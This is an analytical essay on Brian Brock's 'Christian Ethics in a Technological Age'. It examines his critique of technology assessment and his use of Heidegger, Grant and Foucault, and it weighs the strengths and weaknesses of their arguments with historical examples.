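# Brian Brock's "Christian Ethics in a Technological Age": its account of technological thinking

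## The book and the way of judging technology that it rejects

*Christian Ethics in a Technological Age* (Brock, 2010) is a work of theological ethics by the American theologian Brian Brock. Writers on the ethics of technology usually take one device or procedure at a time and ask whether people should use it. Brock is concerned first with technology as a mode of thought, one that, in the words of the book's abstract, treats "all things and relationships as susceptible to human ordering and management". He asks how people in modern societies came to see the world this way, and how Christians might live among machines without thinking this way themselves.

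Brock came to the subject through medicine. After a degree in biology, he took a master's in biomedical and clinical ethics at Loma Linda University in California, where two research projects troubled him. He described them in AI and Faith's *Interview with Brian Brock*. One team was exploring how to transplant the hearts of infant baboons into human infants. Another was keeping six to eight anencephalic babies (babies born without most of the brain) alive in incubators to harvest their organs. Both teams defended the work with "a theology I didn't recognize", and he concluded that he needed more theology to answer them. According to his staff page at the University of Aberdeen, he received a doctorate in Christian ethics from King's College London in 2003 and joined Aberdeen in 2004, where he now holds a personal chair in moral and practical theology. The book began as his doctoral thesis.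 In the interview *Technology, Precursors, Resistance* (2014), a chapter of his *Captive to Christ, Open to the World*, he explains that he went on revising it for years.

### The terms of the argument

*Technological thinking* is the habit of treating things, people and relationships as material to order, manage and improve. Someone can have this habit without using a machine. A parent who sees a meal mainly as a dose of nutrients has it, and so does a manager who sees a conversation as a cost.

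Brock thinks nobody decides to take up this habit. It belongs to a *form of life*, the shared perceptions and practices that people are born into. Jason Thacker, in *What is a Christian's responsibility in a technological age?*, quotes Brock's definition of technology as "a mode of human action into which we are born" (p. 193). The habit is comparable to a first language, which children use to sort the world long before they can question how well it does so.

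*Technocracy* is rule by technical expertise and management, with efficiency as the measure of success. Brock calls the wider order "technological modernity". A set of theses in The New Atlantis lists its features: a drive to make human behaviour regular, confidence that tools can steer the will, belief in inevitable progress, and insistence that every technology is neutral. In the 2014 interview, Brock gives the example of British universities, which were charities for centuries. Some academics who move into their management now think it right to receive business-style performance bonuses, and he says this change alters what counts as "productive" scholarship.

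Much of the book's first half is a *genealogy*, a history of a way of thinking told to show that it arose at a certain time and could have been otherwise. *Finding Life in a World Made Strange*, Andrew Cameron's review article in the journal Churchman, describes the present form of life as the result of a three-hundred-year upheaval. A genealogy can weaken the feeling that things had to be this way, but whether the older ways were better needs a separate argument.

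### The case against technology assessment

Brock's first target is the fifth term, *technology assessment*, the official practice of judging a new technology by forecasting and weighing its effects. Humphries (1976), *Technology assessment*, an article for corporate planners by the president of a technology management firm, shows its place in business. Humphries set out five studies that a company should make of a new technology, and put each as a plain question. The first four ask what the technology could do, how likely it is to work, whether the company can afford it and whether customers will buy it. Assessment comes last, with the question "Will it hurt anything?", when planners already have four sets of reasons to go ahead. Alan Porter, who favoured the practice, described it in *Technology Assessment* as an essential tool of the 1990s for managing technology, though one in need of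 "serious repolishing".

Brock's table of contents shows how much weight he puts on technology assessment. The introduction has one section on the manager and the language of technology assessment and another on the practice's moral commitments, and the conclusion opens with "Demythologizing Technology Assessment".

Brock begins by conceding that technology assessment is the closest thing modern societies have to a widely acknowledged ethics of technology, according to the summary in the Theopolis Institute's *Christian Ethics In Technological Age* (2018). In the United States, it grew out of a government-inspired effort to create a coordinated national policy that would let new technology both profit private companies and serve the public good.

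Brock then charges that the practice rests on assumptions about reality, morality, government, society, work and creation that are themselves technological. Anyone who weighs effects must assume that the future is something to predict and steer, that goods as different as health, money and family ties can go on one scale, and that experts may adjust society from somewhere outside it. The same beliefs make a new machine look like the natural answer to a problem.

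Another problem with this way of judging technology is that it starts late. Brock writes that people commit themselves to "the evaluation of technology after we have already created it" (p. 93). Artefacts "embody collective judgments about what is meaningful to do or make" (p. 11), in a line that Cameron quotes, so their designers have settled a good deal before anyone assesses them. Brock draws here on the Canadian political philosopher George Grant, who compared such judgment to a mirror. In the passage that First Things' *Technological tangles* reproduces, Grant held that people who deliberate about a technology see their own technological outlook reflected back, and so decide for more of it.

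Brock concludes that assessment cannot judge technology, because assessment is itself an expression of technology. He does not propose a better procedure to replace it, and he says Christians must avoid answering technological thinking with "yet another technological or formalist decision-making method" (p. 168, again quoted in Cameron).

The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. People often criticise a form of life from inside it, as Brock himself does, and his book could not exist if shared assumptions made such criticism impossible. But it does follow that assessors will seldom question the beliefs their method needs. Cameron gives an example from the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of industrial accidents. Operators of a French nuclear plant found malfunctions in 63 valves, about 35 percent of those they tested before start-up. The published response was to test valves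 more often and to study a better way of cleaning the air used in some valve operations. Nobody there asked whether the plant had grown too complicated for its operators to understand, though Perrow, who was also evaluating a technology, did.

Cameron also borrows a story that shows a different kind of judgment. The journalist Howard Rheingold asked some Amish families why they kept a shared telephone in a shanty in a meadow and none in their houses. They did not want to become people who interrupt a conversation at home to answer a telephone. An assessor could list interrupted conversations in a table as one more drawback, but would still need to know how much a conversation at home is worth. The Amish had already decided that before the telephone came.

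### An assessment at full scale

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Infertility* (1988) gives a fair picture of the practice in government. The office advised the US Congress. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs and a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations had asked it to study infertility treatment, including in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. Staff visited ten IVF clinics, three sperm banks, two veterans' hospitals and a private practice. Their advisory panel included doctors, lawyers, drug company employees, a Catholic priest and a member of a support group for infertile people. Seventy-two reviewers commented in writing on a late draft.

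The staff estimated that 2.4 million married couples were infertile in 1982, or 8.5 percent of couples in which the wife was between 15 and 44. The overall incidence had stayed roughly level since 1965, but visits to doctors about infertility had risen from about 600,000 in 1968 to about 1.6 million in 1984. Americans spent around $1 billion on treatment in 1987, some 7 percent of it on IVF. The staff estimated that adding IVF to the health insurance of federal civilian employees would cost $25 million.

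In a chapter on ethics, the staff sorted the moral debate into six themes, including the right to reproduce, the status of the embryo and the duties of one generation to another. They did not rule on any of these because they judged that "uniform solutions are questionable" where moral views differ so widely. They then set out nine policy issues, each with options ranging from no action to major change. On the health of children conceived through IVF, for instance, Congress could do nothing and risk missing harmful effects, or it could have officials follow the children from birth to maturity. The staff noted that following the children would intrude on their privacy, cost a growing amount of money, and take away the parents' choice not to tell a child how conception happened.

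Two details in the report closely fit Brock's complaint. The staff acknowledged that infertility is "in some ways a social construct", shaped by how Americans balance children against education and careers, but in the same paragraph they limited the study to technologies that help establish a pregnancy. In a table of reasons for the rising demand, they also noted that the baby-boom generation "expects to control their own fertility". Brock would want to examine that expectation, since control is his whole subject, but the staff only listed it as a cause of demand. Still, they chose these limits for one study, and another team could have chosen different ones. The report is evidence of what assessors tend to leave unexamined, but it doesn't establish Brock's stronger claim about what they are able to judge.

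It also contains the best material for a defence of assessment. Nearly half of the IVF clinics had yet to achieve a live birth. A couple about to pay for treatment in 1988 badly needed to know that, whether or not the people who collected the figure had freed themselves from technological thinking. The staff also estimated that sexually transmitted diseases caused 20 percent of infertility, the most preventable part, and one of their options was federal money for a national system to track chlamydia. Here, weighing effects favoured prevention and health education over more sophisticated treatment, which is hard to reconcile with Grant's mirror. More generally, a forecast of harm gives legislators grounds to change or stop a project. Without that forecast, the project's promoters are likely to decide alone.

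Brock offers little practical guidance here. John Dyer, in his review *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age*, found it hard to come away with concrete actions or methods for future technological questions, and wondered whether wanting them was itself a symptom of the technological ideal. Even if it is, a legislator who must vote next week still has to decide. Brock's position is more defensible if he is read as saying that assessment is useful but incomplete, and that the mistake is to treat it as the whole of moral judgment about technology.

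### What Brock does not claim

Brock does not oppose machines as such. The Theopolis Institute review reports that early in the book he calls it ludicrous to demand a rollback or freeze of technological development. In The Christian Century's *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age, by Brian Brock*, the theologian Jana Bennett adds that he does not want mainline Christians to follow the Amish into revolt. Cameron quotes a passage in which Brock says the theological task is to "desacralize" technological rationality rather than give it up altogether (p. 225), so people may go on using it once they stop revering it.

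The distinction matters to Brock personally. Medical technology saved the life of his son Adam (acknowledgments, p. x), who nearly died in his first week. Brock took the photograph on the book's cover on the fourth day. It shows Adam in an incubator, blindfolded and full of tubes. Brock told his interviewer that he wanted a picture of the technological present that was "neither too dismissive nor too anodyne", and he called the incubator a second womb. Adam has Down syndrome, and Brock also observes that most people now test their pregnancies to avoid having a child like him. The same human skills that kept Adam alive are also used against people "considered imperfect or nonstandard" (p. x). Brock had finished an early version of the book before Adam was born, so the experience was not the source of his argument, but he says the argument helped him understand what he was going through.

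Sheridan (2022), in *Book uncovers hidden moral complexities*, still thought the book's balance was wrong. He recognised the blue glow on the cover as that of the lamps doctors use to treat infant jaundice, one of which had helped his baby son. He hoped the book would analyse how technology sustains life, but it did not. His complaint describes the book fairly, but it does not refute Brock, who does not deny technology's benefits.

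In the 2014 interview Brock put his worry in biblical terms. In Genesis, the first thing Adam and Eve do after the Fall is make an artefact, a loincloth of fig leaves, to cover themselves. Following the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, Brock sees modern technology as a repetition of that act: people who cannot admit guilt try to provide for themselves without God, and to hide the damage from their earlier attempts. He finds fault with the wish to need nobody, not with making things, since in the story God replaces the leaves with "a technically superior coat of animal skins". "Our world is a managed world", he says, and he thinks we could manage ourselves to death, until freedom, spontaneity and trust all become suspect.

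Brock cites the nuclear threat and climate change as evidence that management has become dangerous, but neither example settles much. A defender of management will answer that climate change results from too little management, and that forecasters discovered the danger. Brock also uses the fig leaf to interpret modern life, but this gives readers who don't already accept Genesis as a guide no independent reason to agree. The first half of the book matters partly for this reason, since Brock builds his diagnosis there from thinkers who did not write as Christian theologians.

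### The plan of the book

Part I discusses the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, then Grant, then the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, and ends with a case about a hypothetical machine for testing human eggs. Brock is comfortable drawing on secular thinkers because he thinks the West never managed to erase its Christian inheritance. "All heretics are only relatively heretical", he writes, in a passage that the Theopolis Institute's *Christ-marked* (2011) quotes. Part II gives each of the three a theological reply, as Cameron describes. Augustine, the North African bishop of late antiquity, answers Heidegger that what people make grows out of what they love, so the cure for technology driven by grasping is to reorder love towards service and gratitude. Karl Barth, the Swiss Protestant theologian, answers Grant by locating the true order of the world in Christ's work of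 reconciliation, whereas Augustine's more general idea of order might lead to easy approval of whatever humans build. Bernd Wannenwetsch, a German theologian and later Brock's colleague at Aberdeen, answers Foucault with an account of worship as a political community in which people learn to trust words and to be reconciled with particular neighbours. The remaining chapters apply these replies to the Sabbath and work, food, and sex, and Brock returns to the egg-testing case before closing with technology assessment again.

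## The argument from philosophy: Heidegger on nature, Grant on freedom

Brock takes from Heidegger the idea that technology is a whole way of living, not a collection of products (p. 32). Heidegger came to this idea through the history of physics. He thought that Europeans had to change their idea of what a thing is before they could build an industrial society, and the change shows up even in how they understood a falling stone.

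### A stone before and after Newton

For Aristotle, a stone falls because it is earthy and earth belongs at the centre of the cosmos, while fire rises because it belongs at the edge. Glazebrook (2000), in *From φύσις to Nature, τέχνη to Technology*, reconstructs Heidegger's reading of this physics. What a thing is determines where it belongs and therefore how it moves, so in moving it reaches an end of its own. Growth works the same way, since an acorn becomes an oak and the oak produces more oaks without anybody planning it. A bed, unlike a tree, gets its purpose from outside, from the carpenter. Aristotle borrowed an example from the Greek thinker Antiphon to show the difference: if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed.

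Galileo and Newton gave up this picture. Bodies of different weights, dropped from a tower, land at slightly different times. Galileo attributed the difference to the air and reasoned that without it they would all fall alike. Newton's law of inertia then stated that every body stays at rest, or moves steadily in a straight line, unless a force acts on it. Nobody has ever seen a body on which no force acts, so Heidegger concluded that the physicists had decided beforehand what would count as a body, and had not drawn the law from experience alone. He called this prior decision "the mathematical", his term for whatever people already know about things before they examine them, of which numbers are only the most familiar example.

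First Things' *Let There Be Newton* lists eight changes that Heidegger found in the law. "Every body" includes the moon, so the heavens no longer have their own kind of motion. Circular motion had seemed natural, but now astronomers had to explain why the moon does not fly off in a straight line. A thing's place became "only a position in relation to other positions", which anyone can measure and any other body could occupy. Heidegger summarizes the changes in *Modern Science, Metaphysics, and Mathematics* (1993): "All bodies are alike. No motion is special." In *Off the Beaten Track* he adds that physicists treat an event as a natural event only if it fits this plan.

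Heidegger looked for the mark of modern science in what scientists pass over. A botanist who examines a flower treats it as a specimen of its kind, and this particular flower does not matter. Kochan's *Mathēsis and the Emergence of Early-Modern Science* shows that Heidegger rejected facts, experiments and measurements as that mark, all of which he thought the ancients also had.

After Newton, the tree and the bed are both masses moved by outside forces, and neither has an end of its own that a builder could frustrate. Glazebrook's next step is that nature "rendered purposeless is available for human ends and purposes". She assembles this step from several of Heidegger's works because she thinks he had not yet seen it in 1935.

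That is plausible as history, since the new physics made it easier to see nature as raw material, but the logic is weak, because the physics did not oblige anyone to see it that way. A physicist can leave purposes out of an equation without denying that they exist, and so can calculate how a tree will fall and still think it should be left standing. Kochan also reads the history differently. On his account of Heidegger, early modern scientists kept final causes, the ends for which things happen, but recast them in mathematical form.

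### The power station on the Rhine

Heidegger calls nature *standing reserve* when it is seen as stock, on call for human use. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he gives the example of a hydroelectric station on the Rhine. The station uses the river's pressure to turn turbines, which drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables carries the current wherever someone orders it. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. Now, Heidegger says, the river belongs to the power station and has become "a water power supplier". He expects the reply that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that perhaps it is, but only as something the vacation industry keeps on call for tour groups.

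Heidegger finds the same pattern elsewhere. Coal sits in a stockpile so that it can deliver heat on demand. An airliner waits on the runway with every part ready for take-off. A forester walks the same path as his grandfather did, but takes orders from a timber industry that supplies paper mills, which supply newspapers and magazines. Heidegger notices that people have begun to speak of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic, and fears that human beings will end up as stock themselves.

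To show that this is new, he contrasts the power station with a windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores none of its energy. But medieval millers dammed streams and held the water in ponds until they wanted to grind, so the contrast is less clean than he needs. The Rhine station's size and connection to a grid make it very different from a mill pond, but they do not prove that the miller saw water in a wholly different way.

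### Why better use is not enough

Heidegger would not be satisfied by a call to use technology well, because the wish to have everything under control is part of the outlook that worries him. He accepts the ordinary definition of technology as a means to human ends, and calls it correct even for jet aircraft, but he objects that people stop there. If they see technology only as a tool, they respond to its dangers by seeking tighter control, and the more it seems to slip away, the more urgently they want to master it. Suppose a ministry responds to complaints about a dam by setting targets for fish stocks and visitor numbers as well as for electricity. It has then added fish and visitors to the inventory of things it manages. In *The Turning* (1962), Heidegger says it only seems "as though technology were a means in the hands of man".

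Heidegger did not conclude that people are helpless. "There is no demonry of technology", he writes, and he rejects both pushing on blindly and cursing machines as the work of the devil. He hopes for what he calls a free relationship to technology, which begins when people notice that they have been seeing the river as stock. This gives little guidance to an official who has to decide whether to license a dam. The ministry's targets may not change how anyone sees the Rhine, but they could keep the fish alive, and Heidegger gives no reason to think that unimportant.

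### Brock's reading of Heidegger

Brock thinks Heidegger was asking theological questions without admitting it. According to *Christ-marked*, Brock finds that Heidegger inherited an interest in a creation richer than any creature's thoughts about it from the medieval Scholastics, and a theory of how revelation changes people from the Protestant Reformers. Heidegger wants to know how something outside people can come to them and make them into its likeness. Brock returns this question to theology, where he thinks it started, by asking how Christ meets and transforms people.

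Brock also calls Heidegger an "earth-centered relativist" (p. 61). The charge makes sense because, in Heidegger's account of history, the world appeared to the early Greeks as something that comes forth of its own accord and appears to modern people as stock, but he names no standard above both ages by which to judge them. Brock holds that creation has its own goodness and order, to which people ought to respond (p. 62, as *Finding Life in a World Made Strange* reports).

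Brock has the stronger position on this point. Heidegger contrasts the "monstrousness" of the dammed Rhine with the river in a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, but he has trouble explaining why the poet is right about the river and the power company is wrong. Brock can explain it, because he sees the river as a gift before it is a resource, but his explanation works only for readers who believe in a giver. The theological origin of Heidegger's questions doesn't commit anyone to a theological answer, just as chemistry's partial origin in alchemy doesn't require chemists to return to it.

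### The objection that devices differ

Later philosophers of technology have objected that Heidegger treats very different devices as alike, when the differences between a contact lens and a nuclear warhead surely matter more than anything they share. Andrew Feenberg makes a political version of this objection, which Lewin (2006) explains and disputes in *Freedom and Destiny in the Philosophy of Technology*. Feenberg reads Heidegger as a "substantivist", someone who believes that technology is a power with its own momentum. Feenberg wants citizens to campaign for one design over another, but they would have little reason to do so if substantivism were true. He also doubts that modern people are any keener on control than their ancestors were.

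The best reply starts from Heidegger's remark that what makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree. In the same way, the essence of technology is a way of understanding that people bring to machines and rivers alike, not a machine itself, so Heidegger can grant that contact lenses and warheads are very different. Lewin, quoting the philosopher Iain Thomson, adds that Heidegger is not describing an unusually strong drive for control either, because the people who would do the controlling are turning into stock as well. For example, a hospital manager who counts patients as supply is also counted by someone else as a staffing cost.

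Daniel (2022), in *Technology, Heidegger, Craft*, offers a further defence. He argues that the usual debate over whether tools are neutral or technology determines society cannot explain how technology comes to influence what people want, but that Heidegger can. Someone who sees a river only as a source of power will think to ask only how much power it can give. But Daniel thinks Heidegger put too much weight on thought and language, and he looks to craftwork for a change in practice.

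The reply succeeds, but it changes what counts as evidence. If standing reserve is a way of seeing, a list of machines cannot show how widespread it is. Someone would have to find out how engineers, anglers and barge crews see the Rhine, and they probably see it in several ways in a day. Heidegger claims that the modern outlook "drives out every other possibility of revealing", yet he expects his readers to feel the contrast between the dam and the hymn. They could not feel it if they could see the river only as a source of power. He has better grounds for saying that this way of seeing is common, and strongest where people have budgets to meet.

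### Grant on what modern politics assumes

In *Thinking about Technology* (1987), Grant says that nobody had pondered the technological future more deeply than Heidegger. He knew Heidegger's work closely, and Alexander (1973), introducing an English translation of a Heidegger lecture, credits Grant with conceiving and inspiring the translation. But Heidegger wrote mostly about nature, while Grant wanted to know why democracies find it so hard to refuse a new technology.

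He found the reason in assumptions that most citizens never examine, which *Finding Life in a World Made Strange* summarises from Brock's chapter. Modern people believe they make history, whereas their ancestors saw themselves as taking part in an order they did not make. Modern people also understand freedom as removing whatever stands in the way of the will. On the older view, people were free when they lived in accordance with what human beings are for. Finally, modern people understand reason as a kind of calculation that can find the most efficient way to a goal but cannot determine whether the goal is worth having.

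A legislator who shares these beliefs has few arguments against a machine that works, because an appeal to inherited ways sounds like nostalgia and a judgment that some goals are unworthy sounds like personal taste. Grant blames modern liberalism in particular. In a passage Brock quotes (p. 83), he says that it discredited older ideas of human excellence but put up no barrier to the one idea of excellence that guides the powerful.

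Grant's account leaves out much of what liberals have done. They removed obstacles to the will, such as slavery and compulsory religion, but they also limited it, for example through constitutional courts that strike down laws majorities want. Grant recognised the benefits, and he told his readers to look squarely at the justice in the hope that mastering nature would end hunger, labour and disease. His account describes one strong tendency in modern politics better than it describes the whole.

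### "The computer does not impose on us the ways it should be used"

A computer scientist made this remark. It seems like common sense, since people can choose whether to use computers for tyranny or for medicine. Grant was writing about the remark as early as 1976, according to The Gospel Coalition Australia, and in the 1987 essay he goes through it almost word by word.

Grant begins with the phrase "does not impose". Building a computer requires miners, metallurgists, chemists and factory workers, whose work depends on a science that treats everything as an object to question. Schools train children in that way of knowing long before anyone asks whether they want it. Grant calls such inherited assumptions a "destiny", and argues that because this destiny imposes itself on people, the computer does too. This is the weakest part of his case, because a machine's origins do not determine what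 people do with it. Printers, for example, used the same presses for indulgences and for Luther's attack on them.

Grant is more convincing on "the ways". Even if people choose the purpose, the machine limits how they can pursue it. In his example, teachers assess children's "skills" and "behavior" so that a computer can store the results as school records. Officials must classify such facts before storing them, and a classification makes children look alike wherever it has no category for their differences. He also points to the car. Canadians chose it freely because it suited the distances they had to travel, and it did much to make their economy, politics and habits more like those of the United States. Seventy-five years earlier, someone could have said that the automobile does not impose the ways it should be used, and no one would have objected.

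These claims are about particular machines, so they can be checked. Grant was right that only societies with large corporate institutions could build computers. He also repeated an economist's extrapolation that IBM would be bigger within thirty years than any national economy, and IBM never came close. The argument about classification has held up only in part. A school computer can now keep a teacher's full paragraph about a child, or a film of the child reading aloud, and AI that can work with such material unsorted is an even harder test for the argument. But a ministry that wants to compare ten thousand schools still uses categories and scores.

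The word "should" interests Grant most. "Shall" once meant "owe", as in Chaucer's line about the faith "I shal to god and yow". Grant asks to whom people owe the just use of computers, and thinks modern speakers have no settled answer. In the older understanding, justice made a claim on people whether they liked it or not, and they found their fulfilment in obeying it. Modern people think of goodness as something they create, under headings such as "quality of life", so their obligations are always conditional. The computer scientist therefore relies on a word that the rest of the sentence weakens, because if human will freely determines what happens, nothing outside the will can bind it.

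Sentesy, in *How Technology Changes Our Idea of the Good*, extends the point to television. He thinks viewers must either feel an obligation to act that they are powerless to fulfil, or avoid the obligation by deciding what they will experience.

But the unconditional "should" has not disappeared. The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions to its ban on torture, even in war, and people who defend the ban do not usually attach conditions to it. Grant might answer that they have inherited moral beliefs they can no longer justify, but that is a much more modest claim than saying the old meaning of "should" has gone.

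### The mirror

Near the end of the same essay, Grant compares practical judgment to a mirror, a comparison Brock uses against technology assessment. Grant writes there that the outcome of deliberation is "almost inevitably" a decision for more technology. *Technological tangles* quotes this without the "almost", which turns a strong generalisation into a claim that allows no exceptions.

Grant's main example is the debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. Some people had misgivings about where the research might lead, but the only objections that counted in public were about immediate dangers. Once scientists showed how to deal with those dangers, "the case was closed". The critics could not say what long-term harm to human good they feared, because they and the researchers shared a vocabulary of progress and of "human beings making their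 own future". Grant sees something similar in environmental policy, where governments respond to the damage from technology by calling for more technology.

The DNA debate shows how a worry can drop out of a discussion because nobody can express it as a risk, but it is only one case, and others went differently. Grant hoped that Toronto would win "popular victories over expressways", and it had already won one. In 1971, after a long campaign by residents, the government of Ontario stopped the half-built Spadina Expressway, and the premier said that a transport system should serve people and not the automobile. Toronto then built a subway line along part of the route, which a defender of Grant could cite in reply. But if choosing a subway over a motorway counts as a win for technology, almost any decision a modern city makes will fit the theory.

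Cloning is a harder case for him. *Technological tangles* presents it as a question that modern politics has already settled in favour of progress, yet many governments have banned human cloning. The Council of Europe's 1998 ban appeals to human dignity and objects to treating people as instruments, the kind of language Grant thought was no longer available. "Almost inevitably" is a claim about how often something happens, which Grant did not measure.

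### Claims that are hard to prove, and one that proves itself

*Finding Life in a World Made Strange*, though admiring, concedes that Brock regularly asks readers to accept impressions that are "hard to prove". Its examples come from his use of Grant and include the claims that technological efficiency has become "the chief purpose for which the community exists" (p. 82) and that progress no longer aims to free people from work and disease but has become "progress for its own sake" (p. 86).

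Public spending suggests that rich countries do not exist for efficiency. They put a large share of their budgets into pensions and into care for people who will never work again, and the US government spends more on medical research than on its space agency. Brock could instead make the narrower claim that officials tend to justify even pensions and hospitals in the language of efficiency. A researcher could test that by reading budget speeches from different decades.

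In the same review, Andrew Cameron makes a worse mistake in Brock's defence. Early readers had objected that Brock neglected the benefits of technology, and Cameron writes that such defensiveness "confirms Brock's thesis", since it shows how invested people are in what technology promises. But a reaction supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose eight in ten readers would react defensively if Brock were right. Just as many might do so if he were wrong and had been unfair to something that keeps their children alive. Their defensiveness would then be no evidence either way. And if agreement also counts in Brock's favour, no reader's response can count against him.

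Cameron's point about bias is reasonable, because people who depend on something are often poor judges of it, but authors can be attached to their theories too. A fairer test would be whether people excuse harms from a technology they rely on but condemn similar harms from one they never use. If they judged both alike, Brock's thesis would lose some support.

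## The argument from history: Foucault on prisons, factories and trained habits

Heidegger and Grant worked mostly from written statements, such as a law of physics or a computer scientist's remark. Brock also wants evidence of beliefs people never state. A head teacher may say that every child is different, then seat the children in rows, ring a bell every forty minutes and mark each child out of a hundred. What people do can speak "so much louder, and differently, than what we think or say", Brock writes (p. 102, quoted in *Finding Life in a World Made Strange*). In *Technology, Precursors, Resistance* he credits his doctoral supervisor, Michael Banner, with teaching him to look for the gap between what people say they are doing and what they actually do. Foucault suited this purpose because he studied buildings, rule books and timetables.

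### From the scaffold to the timetable

*Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault's book on the origins of the modern prison, opens with the punishment of Damiens, whom a Paris court sentenced on 2 March 1757 for trying to kill Louis XV. Executioners tortured him in public, pulled his body apart and burned it. Foucault contrasts this with a timetable for young prisoners from about eighty years later. The prisoners got up at five in summer and six in winter, dressed in silence at the first drum roll, and worked nine hours a day. Stewart, in *Foucault on Power, Bodies, and Discipline*, describes these as two penal schemes.

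Foucault thought the reformers chiefly wanted punishment to work better, and to "insert the power to punish more deeply into the social body", whereas the familiar explanation is that Europeans had become more humane. A prison governor could work on a convict every hour for years, while an execution was over in a day and the crowd sometimes sided with the condemned man. Punishment also moved out of sight. *Discipline and Punish* (Protevi, 2020), an outline of Foucault's book, lists the stocks, chain gangs and public torture among the spectacles that disappeared, leaving only the trial and sentence public.

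### The Panopticon

In the late eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the Panopticon. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. Light from a window at the back of each cell shows the inmate in outline to a guard in the tower, while blinds hide the guard. Bentham kept only the first of the old dungeon's three functions, which were to lock prisoners up, deprive them of light and hide them. Foucault writes that "Visibility is a trap" in the passage that New Learning Online's *Michel Foucault on the Power Dynamics in Modern Institutions* reproduces.

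An inmate knows that the guard may be watching but can never tell when, so the safe course is always to behave as if watched. In time he polices himself and, in Foucault's words, "becomes the principle of his own subjection". Inmates would then behave even if the tower were empty. Bentham was surprised that such a prison needed no chains or heavy locks. Foucault called the design "the diagram of a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form", a line that The New Atlantis quotes in a review of a book on social media. He meant that the same arrangement could work on pupils, patients or employees.

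Brock adds a theological reading, calling the Panopticon "a secularized parody of the Christian insight that God sees all things" (p. 113). Bentham might not have minded the comparison, since he used verses from Psalm 139, about a God from whom nobody can hide, as a motto for one version of his plan. But the psalm ends with the speaker asking God to search his heart, which no inmate asks of a guard. The word "parody" makes sense if God's watching is part of his love for people, while the guard watches only to manage them. This contrast is clearer in the psalm than in church history, because Christian teachers have often tried to make children behave by telling them that God is watching.

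### The techniques that spread

Foucault uses *discipline* for training people through timetables, ranking, drill, examination and constant observation. He follows five main techniques through armies, schools, hospitals and factories:

- Enclosure: an army moves its soldiers out of the town and into barracks, and assigns each man a place.
- Ranking: a teacher seats pupils in order of merit and moves them as their marks change.
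- Timetables: a factory owner divides the day by the bell, as monks had done for centuries.
- Drill: a sergeant breaks the loading of a musket into small movements, and recruits repeat each one to a count.
- Examination: a doctor on a ward round compares each patient with a norm and writes down the result.

One institution could combine several of these. Foucault quotes a visitor to the orphanage of the Chevalier Paulet, where the pupils stood each morning in silent rows, as if before a battle. A sixteen-year-old "major" with a sword ordered them into a circle, and young officers reported on their troops' conduct over the past day. The accused could defend themselves, and a council then reached a verdict.

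These methods also changed whose lives went on record, from kings in chronicles to schoolchildren in files. In a passage that appears in First Things' *Individualization descending*, Foucault says that in older societies the powerful stood out as individuals, through portraits, ceremonies and family trees. Under discipline, the people at the bottom become the individuals, because officials measure each of them against a norm.

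Brock finds the same pattern in modern factories and offices, where managers divide up space, sort people by function and synchronise their movements (p. 119). He thinks small differences in rank and pay conceal how alike everyone's life has become (p. 114), and that people's actions in liberal societies are "thoroughly scripted" (p. 174). If they think of freedom as the removal of obstacles, as Grant said, they may not notice this. *Finding Life in a World Made Strange* reports Brock's view that people needed a concept of privacy only because of this regimentation (p. 125). That goes too far, because Greek doctors who took the Hippocratic oath promised to keep their patients' secrets some two thousand years before the first factory.

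### How something becomes a problem

*Problematization* is Foucault's term for how part of life comes to appear as a problem that needs a solution. Brock uses it to explain how modern "thought forms and practices make aspects of life appear as problems" (p. 105, quoted in John Dyer's review), which people then expect to solve with tools and methods.

One example is the "dangerous individual", which *Dangerousness and the dangerous individual in French historiography* describes as central to Foucault's thought. In 1825 a Paris servant, Henriette Cornier, calmly killed a neighbour's small daughter and could give no reason for it. Judges knew how to deal with someone who killed for money or in a frenzy, but Cornier fit neither case. Psychiatrists diagnosed such cases as homicidal monomania, a madness that might show no symptom except the crime. Courts that had asked what the accused had done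 now began to ask what kind of person the accused was and what that person might do next, which required experts and files. People had always feared some of their neighbours, but it was new to treat the danger as something a profession could measure and manage.

### Why people enjoy it

Discipline may explain why people comply, but Brock also wants to explain why many people love their technical work. In his example, a chemist can take real pleasure in making napalm stickier without ever thinking about what it does to a body (pp. 134–135). Brock blames the division of labour, which separates the task, and the enjoyment of it, from its social and political setting (p. 133). He later calls this "forgetfulness of the social character of work" the real social explosive of our time (p. 233). Jana Bennett's review mentions a companion example about the use of weapons, in which bomber crews at high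 altitude see a faceless mass where soldiers once met an enemy in person.

The history of napalm supports Brock only in part. Louis Fieser, the Harvard chemist whose team invented it in 1942, later said that he had no right to judge its morality just because he had invented it. But Fieser developed napalm as a weapon and knew what it was for; he had decided that its use was someone else's business. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, left the atomic bomb project in 1944, once he believed that Germany would not build a bomb. Divided labour makes it easier for people to avoid asking whether their work is right, but they can still ask.

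Brock's other explanation is spectacle. Planners can skip the hard work of saying what a project is for and rely on "the inarticulate persuasion of the spectacle", which makes anyone who wants to discuss its aims look "positively obscurantist" (p. 141). Andrew Cameron's *Finding Life in a World Made Strange* gives the example of Honda's 2003 advertisement "Cog", in which the parts of a car knock into one another across a long room until a finished Accord appears. A voice then says how nice it is "when things just work". The crew needed 606 takes, but nobody appears on screen. Cameron compares the viewer's awe to what a medieval person might have felt before a holy relic.

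But awe settles political arguments less reliably than Brock suggests. The Moon landing was perhaps the greatest technological spectacle of the twentieth century, yet Americans still argued about the cost of the space program. Congress had begun to cut NASA's budget before the landing, and NASA later cancelled the last three planned landings.

### Work and small-scale resistance

Brock's book says that good work should be communal, reflective and playful. In *Technology, Precursors, Resistance*, an interviewer challenged him on this, saying that two academics can perhaps work this way but asking about everyone whose employer decides how they work.

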